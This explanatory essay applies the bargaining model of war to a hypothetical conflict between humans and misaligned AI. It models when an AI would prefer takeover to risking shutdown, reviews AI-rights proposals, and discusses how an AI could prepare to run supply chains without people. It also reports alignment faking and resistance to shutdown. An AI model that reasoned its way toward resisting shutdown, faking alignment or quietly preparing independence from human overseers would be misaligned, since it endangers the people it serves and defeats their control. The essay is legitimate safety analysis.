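# The costs of open conflict between humans and advanced AI, and the room they leave for a deal

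## Why costly fighting leaves room for a deal

The bargaining model of war is a standard tool in political science and economics for explaining why wars happen. It treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, such as territory or control of a government, and can either agree on how to share it or fight over it. Because fighting uses up part of it, some way of sharing it should leave both sides better off than fighting would. Researchers mostly use the model to study what stops the two sides from finding such a deal.

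Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have applied the model to a hypothetical war between humanity and AI systems strong enough to contest control of the world's resources. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2024) argues that scenarios of such a war overlook the fact that most conflicts never turn into wars, because both sides lose something by fighting. An AI might want what humans have and still do better by settling for part of it. How much better depends on what the fight would destroy and how much was at stake.

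### The two sides, and what counts as open conflict

The two sides are humanity and a misaligned AI, meaning an AI that competes with humans for resources because its goals differ from those its developers intended. The AI need not be malicious. One of Goldstein's reasons for expecting competition is instrumental convergence, the idea that more power, autonomy and resources would help an AI achieve its goals, whatever they are.

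Neither side is really a single agent. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) treats all the AI systems in use at one time, including copies and variants, as one bargaining party, and infers that party's preferences from what its members reliably do. This requires no assumptions about the inner states of AI systems and no formal negotiations, since it is enough that each side's conduct affects what the other gets. Goldstein also leaves open the make-up of the AI side, which could be one superintelligent system, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or something like a union, company or government of different AIs. If the AIs have no state of their own, the fighting would look like a civil war between two ethnic groups in one country. Mohseni points out that if the AI is only a tool with no goals of its own, the second party is whoever controls it.

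Open conflict is a contest of force over who controls the resources, in which both sides know they are fighting. Goldstein similarly defines war as large-scale, sustained violence in pursuit of some goal. Open conflict therefore excludes accidents. In *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, Totschnig (2025) distinguishes an AI that does catastrophic harm while carrying out its assigned objective in a way nobody anticipated from an AI that comes to see humans as a threat and deliberately tries to eliminate them. An AI could agree to refrain from harm in exchange for a concession only if the harm is deliberate.

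A side's disagreement point is what it gets if no deal is made. In the classic model of war, this is the war itself. Mohseni uses the term more loosely, for whatever would follow if the two sides stopped cooperating, which could be much less severe than war. In either sense, a deal that beats the disagreement point may still be a bad one. Mohseni stresses that an agreement can be peaceful and acceptable to both parties and yet leave the weaker one worse off than if the two had never met.

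An AI has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its lead is large enough to let it take control of the world against all opposition. Such an AI would almost certainly win an open conflict, but it might still suffer heavy losses, just as an army that is certain to take a city can lose half its soldiers in the attack. People often confuse being sure to win with winning at little loss.

### Fearon's puzzle

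The modern form of the model comes from the political scientist James Fearon. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that wars are costly but keep happening. Some happen because leaders are irrational and neglect the costs, and others because the leaders who order the war enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. Fearon sets both explanations aside, though he thinks the second is very important in practice, and asks whether two rational parties, each bearing its own costs, would ever fight.

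Many scholars had thought it enough to say that war is rational when each side expects to gain more than it loses. Fearon replies that this explains why a side might prefer war to the status quo, but not why it would prefer war to every available settlement. When a war ends, the two sides have some division of what they fought over, and both have suffered losses to reach it. They would have been better off agreeing to that division at the start. Fearon calls this the ex post inefficiency of war, where "ex post" means judged after the event. Both sides can foresee this inefficiency, so explaining a war requires showing what kept them from a bargain.

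A model's conclusions about conflict depend heavily on whether it lets the parties bargain. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which the human authorities can either trust an advanced AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI can either cooperate or fight. If the AI's incentive to confront is zero or greater, the only equilibrium is conflict, in which the humans strike and the AI fights. But none of the game's four possible outcomes involves one side offering the other a larger share to keep the peace. If the parties can make offers, an AI that would gain more from war than from today's arrangement has a reason to demand a better arrangement, but not necessarily a reason to fight.

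### Deriving the range

The prize is everything the two sides are dividing, and it has a total value of 1. Under a deal, the AI gets a share x and humans get 1 − x. If they fight, the AI wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole prize. Fighting also costs the AI c_A and humans c_H, win or lose. These costs of conflict are measured as shares of the prize. They don't include the loss of the prize itself, which p already covers.

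Assume for now that both sides are risk-neutral, so that each values a gamble at its average payoff. (A risk-averse side values a gamble at less than that.) The AI's average payoff from fighting is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A.

It prefers any deal that gives it more than this. Humans win with probability 1 − p, so fighting is worth 1 − p − c_H to them, and they prefer any deal in which 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_H. Rearranged, that condition is x < p + c_H. So both sides prefer a deal to a fight whenever the AI's share lies between

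p − c_A and p + c_H.

This set of divisions is the bargaining range. Its width, from the least the AI would accept to the most humans would concede, is c_A + c_H, which doesn't depend on each side's odds of winning.

If the AI would win a war with probability p = 0.6, and the losses from fighting are c_A = 0.1 of the prize for the AI and c_H = 0.2 for humans, then war is worth 0.5 to the AI (0.6 − 0.1) and 0.2 to humans (0.4 − 0.2). Both sides would do better with any deal that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.8 of the prize. This range is 0.3 wide, which equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

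In Fearon's illustration, two people are dividing $100. Either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each person, and any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) point out in *Causes of War* that one deal is always available in this model, which is to give each side a share equal to its chance of winning. A side that accepts this deal gets what it would have won on average by fighting, without the cost of the war.

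The costs of fighting are relative to the prize, which matters a great deal when one of the parties is an AI. Fearon notes that if two states have little to gain from beating each other, their costs in the model are large even when neither expects much damage. Conversely, the same damage counts for less when the prize is bigger. The essay *The puzzle of war* describes two sides fighting over 10 million gold pieces. The stronger side has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would spend at least 2 million on the fight. The stronger side should therefore accept anything above 4 million and the weaker anything above 2 million, which leaves 4 million, or 40% of the prize, to bargain over. If the prize were 100 million and the expenses stayed the same, that 4 million would be only 4% of it.

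Each side also counts costs by its own values. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton warns that conflict that is costly by human values need not be costly by the values of the AI systems involved. A war that killed a great many people but left every data centre standing might add enormously to c_H and hardly at all to c_A. It would widen the range by raising what humans would concede to avoid it, but it would hardly change the AI's minimum demand, because only c_A lowers that.

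### When fighting destroys part of the prize

Wars also wreck the thing in dispute. Robert Powell, another political scientist, builds this in directly. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, supposes that fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, so that the winner collects only 1 − d. War is then worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans. The AI accepts any share above p(1 − d). Humans accept any deal that leaves them more than (1 − p)(1 − d), so the most they would concede is everything except that amount. The range runs from

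p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

Subtract the lower end from the upper and the terms in p cancel, leaving a width of d.

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, each side values the war at half of 0.8, which is 0.4. The AI's share under a deal can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

Powell gives the intuition in terms of appeasement. Suppose humans concede exactly p(1 − d), the smallest share that stops the AI from fighting. The AI is then no better off than it would have been at war, so humans get everything that peace saves, which is d. This holds however little the AI starts with. Suppose it controls a tenth of the prize, with p = 0.5 and d = 0.2 as before. It would rather fight, for an average of 0.4, than keep its 0.1. Humans can raise its share to 0.4 and keep 0.6, whereas war would leave them an average of 0.4. Quadrupling the AI's share is painful, but it leaves humans 0.2 better off on average than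 war would.

The two versions of the model differ in who bears the loss. Each side bears its fixed costs whether it wins or loses. Only the winner bears the destruction of the prize, so the AI's expected loss from destruction is pd and the humans' is (1 − p)d. A stronger AI therefore expects to lose more from destruction, because it is more likely to win the damaged prize. A real war would involve both kinds of loss, which add together to make the width d + c_A + c_H. In every version, the width equals the total value the fight would destroy, which is 1 minus the sum of what the two sides expect from fighting.

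### Odds and costs do different jobs

The odds set where the range lies, and the value destroyed sets how wide it is. Changing one at a time makes this visible.

| Odds and costs | AI's share under a deal | Width |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6, c_A = 0.1, c_H = 0.2 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.30 |
| p = 0.3, same costs | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.30 |
| p = 0.6, both costs halved | 0.55 to 0.70 | 0.15 |
| p = 0.5, d = 0.2 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 |
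| p = 0.8, d = 0.2 | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.20 |
| p = 0.5, d = 0.05 | 0.475 to 0.525 | 0.05 |

When the AI grows stronger and nothing else changes, the whole range slides upward. Humans get worse terms, but there is as much room for agreement as before. When fighting becomes cheaper, the range closes in from both ends, and nobody's chance of winning has to change for that to happen. (A share cannot be less than 0 or more than 1, which starts to cut into the range with fixed costs once p is close to 1.)

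Arguments about AI takeover often consider only p, the AI's chance of winning. That chance roughly determines how much the AI could demand, but whether it would rather fight than accept a deal depends on what it would lose even if it won: hardware, time, or the human work it relies on. Mohseni represents reliance on human work with a separate parameter, the AI's independence, which is the fraction of its full output that it could produce with no human labour, institutions or infrastructure. An AI with an independence of 0.3 that wins a war but loses its human suppliers is left running at 30% of capacity.

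A wide range of acceptable deals does not guarantee peace. The model so far doesn't specify which deal the parties will pick or how they will reach it, and each side wants the deal that favours it most. Baliga and Sjöström analyse a game in which either side can try to lock itself into a demand it cannot back down from, for instance by occupying disputed ground. If only one side succeeds, the other gives way. If both succeed, there is a war that neither wanted. Raising the cost of war in this game makes war *more* likely, because a rival who dreads fighting will concede more, which makes it more tempting to gamble on grabbing first. The width of the range therefore measures how much both sides lose if they fail to agree, not how likely they are to keep the peace.

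### What the result takes for granted

Fearon's argument needs three assumptions, none of which he considers especially strong. First, there is some true probability that one side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, both sides are risk-neutral or risk-averse. If both are risk-averse, they would prefer some splits to fighting even if fighting had no costs, because each values a guaranteed share more than a gamble with the same average. Third, the prize is divisible, so that some feasible split falls within the range both sides prefer to fighting.

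Most of what states have fought over seems divisible. Fearon's examples include the American purchases of Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and he adds that side payments can compensate when an object is hard to split. Much of what an AI might want, such as computing power, energy or money, is even easier to divide than land. But Goldstein points to two things that are hard to divide, the AI's freedom to improve itself and the humans' ability to switch it off. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement and expects any bargain over an off-switch to be unusually hard, because either concession would change which side is stronger.

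Baliga and Sjöström list further simplifying assumptions that are standard in this literature: each side acts as a unit and sees the situation accurately, neither has to pay for an army before the war, and the war ends the game for good. Theorists have relaxed each of these in some model. For humans and AI, the least realistic may be that each side acts as a unit, since a government or a company could start a conflict whose costs fall mostly on other people.

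If a range exists, why do deals fail? The literature since Fearon has three standard answers.

- **Private information.** Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to misstate them in order to get better terms.
- **Commitment problems.** A deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later.
- **Indivisibility.** The prize can only be split in a few ways, and none of them falls inside the range.

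Fearon already thought indivisibility the least convincing of these, and Powell argues that it is really a commitment problem. Two sides fighting over one indivisible throne could instead draw lots for it, with the odds set to match their chances in a war. Both would prefer this lottery to war, because each would have the same chance of getting the throne and neither would suffer the losses of a war. But the loser of the draw could still start a war. Powell makes the same point about parties who enjoy risk, and about situations where striking first brings a large advantage. As long as fighting is costly, there are agreements that everyone involved prefers to it, and the difficulty is making sure the parties keep them. Mistaken odds and shifting power belong to the first two answers, and either can eliminate a bargaining range that seemed wide.

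### Goldstein's application to humans and AI

*Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein 2025) is the most direct attempt to apply this model to AI. It appeared as a preprint in September 2024 and in the journal *AI & Society* in July 2025. Goldstein accepts that costly fighting creates a range of deals that both sides would prefer to war, but argues that humans and AIs are unusually likely to miss it. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. Those capabilities also keep growing, so humans have reason to doubt that an AI will honour a deal once it is more capable. And the two sides share few of the conventional limits, such as borders or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, that have helped human enemies contain their wars.

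Goldstein's preprint, which uses the version of the model with a destroyed fraction, misstates the upper end of the range. It gives the two ends as p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d), but the second expression is what humans expect to get from a war. The upper end is the largest share the AI can have before humans would rather fight, which is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), as in Powell's derivation. In Goldstein's own example of even odds and 20% destruction, the misprinted formula puts both ends at 0.4, which leaves no range, while the correct one gives 0.4 to 0.6. The error doesn't affect his argument, which depends only on the existence of a range, but calculating the range's width requires the corrected formula.

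Goldstein illustrates the argument about stopping places with a game in which two sides get 0.4 each if they keep their war limited and 0.1 each if they fight a total war. If these are shares of one prize, a limited war destroys 20% of it and a total war destroys 80%. At even odds, both sides would prefer a deal to a limited war if it gave each of them between 0.4 and 0.6. For a total war, that range widens to between 0.1 and 0.9. If the two sides couldn't keep a war limited, the war would be far worse, but they would also have a much stronger reason to settle beforehand, provided they foresaw that it would become total.

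Goldstein restricts this argument to AI whose goals conflict with those of humans, that can reason strategically about what others will do, and that has roughly human-level power. He means systems with broadly the range of abilities that people have, enough to mount cyberattacks, drone attacks or chemical and biological terrorism. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and he says strategic models of conflict would be pointless for much stronger ones. Nobody uses game theory to explain what happens when a person steps on an ant-hill, because "the costs of conflict decrease as disparities in power approach the limit". Mohseni reports that Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib, in their work on giving AIs property and contract rights, likewise set aside the most capable AIs, which may need nothing from humans and run no risk in attacking them.

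The middle range between these extremes may not be as wide as Goldstein says. Much of his argument for why war might happen rests on the prospect that AI capabilities will rise fast and in sudden jumps. If they do, AI systems could pass through the middle range quickly, and the most important conflicts would fall outside the range he considers.

The ant-hill comparison also combines the claim that the person is sure to win with the claim that the person loses nothing by winning. Only the second claim closes the bargaining range, and it does not follow from the first. An AI could be certain to defeat every army on Earth and still depend on the people who run its power stations. Mohseni's model has separate quantities for the AI's independence and for what it would lose in a conflict, and assumes that growing capability raises its independence and shrinks its losses relative to everything it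 can produce. Both assumptions about how the technology will develop are plausible, but they do not follow from the bargaining model.

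## The AI's risk of losing, and what it gets if it does not fight

An AI deciding whether to fight has to weigh the risk of losing against the risk that, if it keeps the peace, its developers will switch it off or retrain it anyway. The bargaining model includes the first risk through p, the AI's chance of winning. It leaves out the second because it assumes that the AI is sure to receive its share of a deal.

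### What defeat costs an AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) treat anything people might do to keep an AI from pursuing its goals as a human attack: shutting it down, retraining it, or controlling it totally. Retraining counts even though the software keeps running, because an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers will find very few once its developers have trained it to want something else. Any of these defeats leaves the AI with almost nothing it wanted, so the bargaining model assigns defeat a value of zero.

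An AI that loses may still get something, because humans could suspend it instead of destroying it. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, distinguish a kill-switch, which destroys a system, from an off-switch, which suspends it and stores its state and its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it can resume later. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of winning and expects that, if it lost, humans would eventually restart it on terms worth a tenth of the prize. Fighting is then worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 of the prize to the AI, compared with 0.2 if losing left it with nothing. Leniency towards a beaten AI therefore makes attacking more attractive. If the tenth comes out of the humans' winnings, war is also worth less to them, and they would concede up to 0.28 of the prize to avoid it.

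### Only shared losses widen the range

A chance of defeat lowers the smallest share the AI would accept in a deal. Unless one side is risk-averse, any change in the odds shifts the range of deals both sides would accept without widening it, because the AI's expected loss from defeat is the humans' expected gain.

A chance that both sides lose leaves room for a deal. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of taking over the world, and its attempt has a further 10% chance of destroying the world by accident. In the remaining 70% of cases, humans defeat it. Fighting is then worth 20% of the world to the AI and 70% to humans, and the other 10% is lost. The AI would accept any share above 20%, and humans would concede up to 30%. If the AI proposes a 75/25 split in the humans' favour, each side gains five percentage points over fighting. In general, if p is the AI's chance of winning and q is the chance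 that both lose, the AI's share can lie anywhere from p to p + q.

Suppose the developers reveal safeguards that the AI had not allowed for, and its chance of winning falls to 5% while the accident risk stays at 10%. The range moves to between 5% and 15%. Better security lets humans offer the AI less, but the range stays just as wide. If the AI could instead attempt a takeover with no risk of accident, winning 20% of the time and losing to humans the other 80%, the range would shrink to a single point at 20%.

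Deleting the AI can also destroy value instead of transferring it to humans, because they lose the work it would have done for them. Suppose only this AI can produce a tenth of the prize. A human victory that ends in deletion then yields 0.9, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 to humans, and they would concede up to 37% to avoid it. The range is now 20% to 37%.

### What an AI gets by staying peaceful

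Denis Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* contains a model of the other risk, that of carrying on under human control. Time runs in steps, and the AI earns a reward r in every step in which it is running. It values a reward one step later at γ times a reward now, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient AI. In each step humans shut the AI down for good with a fixed probability h. (Saklakov calls this p, which here already stands for the AI's chance of winning.) The chance that the AI is still running after t steps is (1 − h)^t, so staying peaceful is worth

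r + γ(1 − h)r + γ²(1 − h)²r + … = r / (1 − γ(1 − h)).

The alternative is to take over at once. The AI pays a one-off cost C, earns nothing in that step, and then collects r in every later step with no risk of shutdown. That is worth

−C + γr + γ²r + … = −C + γr / (1 − γ).

Setting r = 1 measures everything in steps of reward. The AI prefers takeover whenever C is below the threshold

C* = γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h)).

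With γ = 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk per step, peace is worth about 50.25 steps of reward and takeover is worth 99 minus its cost. The AI would therefore fight if takeover cost less than 48.75 steps, nearly half of what it stood to gain. A more impatient AI is much less willing to fight. At γ = 0.9 and a 10% shutdown risk, it would fight only if takeover cost less than about 3.7 steps. At γ = 0.5, it would not fight even if takeover cost nothing and peace carried a 50% shutdown risk per step, because it cares too little about the future.

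Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability p, that the AI pays C either way, and that failure means permanent shutdown. The threshold becomes

C* = pγ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h)).

In the example with γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk, a 90% chance of success lowers the threshold from 48.75 to about 38.9, and a 75% chance lowers it to 24. Below about 51% the AI would not attack even if attacking were free. The break-even odds depend heavily on how often humans shut down an AI that is behaving itself:

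| Shutdown risk per step (γ = 0.99) | Value of peace, in steps of reward | Highest cost worth paying for a certain takeover | Lowest chance of success worth trying at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | none | none |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 | 92% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 48.7 | 51% |
| 5% | 16.8 | 82.2 | 17% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 | 9% |

For an AI with a 20% chance of taking over, fighting is worth at most 19.8 steps of reward. The AI would not fight if its risk of being shut down were 1% per step, but it would prefer to fight if that risk rose above about 4%.

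Saklakov does not specify how long a step is, which makes these figures hard to interpret. A 1% risk per day makes shutdown within a year about 97% likely, while a 1% risk per year is low for commercial software. The model also gives the AI the same reward per step before and after a takeover. An AI that spends its time on its owner's projects may get much less of what it wants before a takeover than after one, which would make peace worth less to it than the table suggests.

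The model doesn't include bargaining, but it does show what humans could offer. Suppose an AI is certain to win at a cost of 20 steps of reward, so that takeover is worth 79. Humans could make peace worth as much by cutting the shutdown risk to about 0.27% per step, or by letting the AI earn more in each step. Reversible suspension would also help. If the AI came back promptly from half of its shutdowns, the risk of permanent loss would fall from 1% to 0.5% per step and peace would be worth about 67. The cost below which a certain takeover is worthwhile would then drop from 48.75 to about 32. Leniency therefore encourages fighting by making a lost war less bad for the AI, but it also discourages fighting by making peace safer.

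### Detection and control

In Saklakov's model, a cooperating AI risks being shut down. If humans could tell perfectly which systems were acting against instructions, a peaceful AI would face no such risk and a hostile one would rarely succeed. Poor detection makes peace worth less to the AI, because of false alarms, and raises its chance of winning a fight, because humans miss some attacks.

Salib and Goldstein think present systems are weak enough for humans to control reliably. Their example is GPT-4, which OpenAI could turn off instantly. This is good evidence that developers can stop a model running on their own machines once they decide to, but much weaker evidence that they will notice when they need to. Salib and Goldstein also cite experiments in which models hid unwanted goals from testers. In one, Anthropic deliberately built a misaligned version of Claude, which reasoned that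 it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed every evaluation. Alexander and Simon, writing in October 2026, add that switching off a rogue AI that resists may be far harder and more precarious than switching off one that cooperates. These points do not give a value for p or h, but they are a reason not to infer an AI's chance of winning from the existence of an off-switch.

### Why both sides might attack

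In Saklakov's game, peace is possible as long as the AI would lose by fighting. Salib and Goldstein argue that the situation is worse under present law, because each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does. In their model, each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own projects.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
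|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning holds for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 by ignoring each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if neither had made it.

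The numbers are illustrative, but they rest on specific assumptions. A successful attacker gets the resources its rival would have used. Attacks use up or destroy resources, and two attacks destroy more than one does. Striking first is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein also assume that any attack is all-out, because a rival that survives can regroup and hit back.

They blame the law for much of this. An AI is its developer's property, and a developer has an incentive to replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. If the AI resists, courts, police and perhaps armies will side with the owner. The company benefits from the replacement, while everyone bears the risk of retaliation. Threatening the AI with punishment won't deter it, since it already expects to lose everything.

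In this game, peace is worth 6,000 in total and mutual attack destroys 4,000 of it. Each side expects a sixth of the total from a mutual war, so both would prefer a deal that gives the AI between one sixth and five sixths. They fight anyway because neither can make an offer or commit to one. The range of acceptable deals is much narrower if the AI expects to catch humans off guard. Attacking is then worth 5,000 to the AI and only 1,000 is lost, so the AI would demand at least five sixths, which leaves a range one sixth wide.

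### Contract and property rights

Humans could try to avoid war by promising the AI that nobody will delete it or change its goals. Salib and Goldstein model such a promise as raising the AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 when it submits and humans exploit its labour, which leaves humans with 3,500. The AI then does better by submitting than by fighting back (1,500 against 1,000), and humans do better by exploiting the AI than by ignoring it (3,500 against 3,000), so the two sides avoid war. But the result is fragile. If the payoff for a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could give the AI more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting while leaving humans the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it. The promise is also hard to believe, because every improvement in the AI's treatment leaves humans worse off and they could reverse it later.

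Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs rights that create new value. AIs could make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, much as corporations can. Courts could enforce a contract to supply a vaccine formula in exchange for computing time, and both parties would gain from it. A contract not to start a war would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000. But trade can continue indefinitely unless an attack ends it, and after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001.

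Mutual attack is still an equilibrium in the new game, because an AI that expects humans to strike should strike too. The game is now a stag hunt, in which both sides do best by cooperating, but each should cooperate only if it trusts the other to do the same. If trade is worth V in total, an AI should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that humans will cooperate is above 1,000 / (V − 4,000). That threshold is 99.9% at V = 5,001, so trade that only just beats a surprise attack is almost useless for keeping the peace. The threshold falls to 50% at V = 6,000 and about 17% at V = 10,000. Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights before AIs become dangerous, partly so that humans will have a record of cooperation by then.

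They leave out discounting and remark that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade. With a constant discount factor that is wrong, because the total value of endless trade has a limit. If each round is worth 3 and the discount factor is 0.99, as it is in Saklakov's example, endless trade is worth 300. It reaches 5,000 only if the discount factor is at least 0.9994. Adding rounds cannot close that gap, though trades that were larger or grew over time could.

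Some evidence from human affairs suggests that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in those studies were roughly equal in ability and could expect to keep needing each other, and it's not clear that either would be true of humans and a very capable AI.

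### Objections to the proposal

In *44*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) pressed Salib on what happens if both sides can see that trade will end. If AIs will eventually be so strong that they no longer need humans, humans have a reason to strike before then, and AIs have a reason to strike before the humans do. Salib accepted this reasoning and said people should be "medium worried" about it. He said that under the model, war starts now if both sides can foresee a near date at which trade stops being worthwhile.

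He replied that the date may be far off, because trade depends on comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than humans at everything gains by hiring them if its own time or hardware has a more valuable use. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers and keep every chip working on prime numbers. This argument fails if the AI is short of something that humans also need. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI limited by energy, which would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. Filan raised two further problems. Comparative advantage guarantees that some wage exists, but not that anyone can live on it, and explaining a job to a human might take a very advanced AI more effort than doing the job itself. Salib conceded that both could happen.

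A more direct worry is that rights would let an AI get rich and then buy the means to win. Salib and Goldstein answer that rights add danger only if they turn an AI that still has something to fear from humans into one that has nothing to fear or gain from them. They would make the rights conditional on the AI's duties, such as reporting how it uses its computers and not improving its own capabilities without human oversight. Their case that rights lower the risk overall depends on the model's assumption that an AI without rights is practically certain to attack. If such an AI would probably not attack, as Saklakov's model implies when its odds are poor and the risk of shutdown is low, then giving it the means to grow stronger could easily increase the danger.

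The off-switch is the most contested issue. According to Alexander and Simon, Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark have all voiced concern that rights for AI would get in the way of shutting down a dangerous system. How much they would depends on the kind of rights. A state can dissolve a corporation at its discretion, so giving an AI corporate rights would create no new legal obstacle to shutting it down, but would also give the AI little security. At the other extreme, *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs own their weights and the computing resources they need to exist, as a right that nobody could take away. That would make peace worth much more to an AI, but would leave humans with far fewer ways to stop it if it turned out to be hostile.

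Alexander and Simon argue that even if American law recognised some AIs as natural persons with a right to go on existing, it would still allow a mandatory off-switch that suspends a system and preserves it, much as it allows quarantine or detention before trial. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Such a rule would reduce a cooperative AI's risk of permanent loss while still letting humans stop a dangerous one. For this to affect the AI's decision whether to fight, it would have to believe that humans would eventually switch it back on.

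## The AI's dependence on human-run supply chains

Defeating humans could also disable an AI, because people operate the grid that powers its chips and make replacements when the chips fail. If the AI killed those people, it might soon run out of electricity.

Heninger makes this case in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an essay for AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI. TAI means transformative AI, or AI powerful enough to remake society. The essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who compared defeat by a far more capable AI to everybody on Earth falling dead within the same second. Heninger accepts that humans could lose this way, but argues that the AI would lose too.

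Power stations need staff and spare parts, and the parts come from factories that need staff and parts of their own. Heninger estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most advanced AI, lasts five to seven years. Making a new one requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with steps spread across the world and a few companies dominating each. Engineers learn much of the necessary skill from other engineers on the job rather than from manuals, and rival organisations have struggled to copy it.

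In the bargaining model, this dependence could make c_A almost as large as the prize. If an AI were sure to win but would lose 90% of the prize by killing everyone, it would prefer any deal worth more than 10% of the prize.

### Objections to the argument

Heninger agrees that a sufficiently capable AI might work out how to run these supply chains by itself, but says it couldn't be confident without trying, so killing everyone first would mean betting its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce this risk but not remove it, since most people have good hands and still can't do most skilled jobs. The argument is weaker for an AI that expects its developers to delete it next month, because it has much less to lose by gambling.

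The AI could instead practise running the supply chains it needs before any conflict begins. Heninger thinks people would notice, because manufacturing semiconductors or running its own grid would be much harder for an AI to hide than lying about its goals. But noticing would help only if people objected, and they might not, because companies already want automated factories and an AI that learned to run one would look like a successful product.

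The AI could also enslave or persuade people with the right skills until it learned to do without them. Heninger replies that it would need the cooperation of every relevant group, across many countries, which is harder than winning over a few people in one place. That is true if the AI has to persuade people one at a time, but less obviously so if it already controls governments or employers, because most people in a supply chain do their jobs without asking who benefits in the end.

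The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. Heninger answers that people who expect an AI to seize power usually assume it has long-term goals, which it would have to survive to pursue. Without such goals, it has less reason to attack. He grants that some people kill others and then themselves, so an AI could do the same.

A commenter on the AI Impacts page makes a broader criticism: Heninger agrees with them that an AI would need people for some time, but never tries to solve the problem as the AI would, and so misses "obvious partial mitigations". The commenter suggests imagining what the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company could do to help an AI keep running without people. The officer could presumably stockpile chips, order spare transformers or buy a site with its own power supply, and none of these would look like preparation for war.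 Each would make the AI a little less dependent on people, so the practical question is how long it could last on what it had prepared.

### How long the machines would keep running

If everyone died tomorrow, power would fail first. Grid operators have to match supply to demand every second, gas plants burn fuel as it arrives by pipeline, and the backup generators at a data centre usually have fuel for a few days at most. Chips that lose their cooling shut down within minutes. Most data centres would probably shut down within days or weeks, though a few might last longer on hydroelectric power.

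An AI that planned ahead could last longer without people. Software can do much of the work in a grid control room, which consists of reading screens and sending commands, and most of the demand for electricity would disappear along with the people. The AI would need only a few well-supplied sites. Some data centres are already moving towards generating their own power. The American firm Hyperscale Data, for example, is considering 40 megawatts of gas power at its Michigan site, according to ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД*. But software can't mend a pipeline or replace a burnt-out transformer, so without robots these measures would only delay a shutdown.

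The chips would last much longer than the frequency of training failures suggests. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a failure interrupts training on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs every 18 minutes. But most interruptions don't destroy hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training software fixed 73% of failures. Restarting doesn't need people. On a cluster of 504 GPUs, Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) found that automatic retries eventually succeeded in a third of cases, compared with an eighth for manual recovery.

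If a fraction f of an AI's chips fails for good each year and it can't replace them, the share still working after t years is (1 − f)^t. The best recent data for estimating f come from Meta's training runs on about 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about 0.84 per server per year. At the usual eight GPUs per server, that is 0.105 per GPU per year. Faults in the GPUs' own memory, processors and sensors caused 214 of the 678 interruptions. If every one of those had permanently disabled a GPU, f would be 0.105 × 214/678, or about 3.3% a year. Including another 122 interruptions caused by connection faults, some of which also involved GPUs, raises the figure to 5.2%. The true rate of permanent loss is probably lower, since many of these chips would have worked again after a reset.

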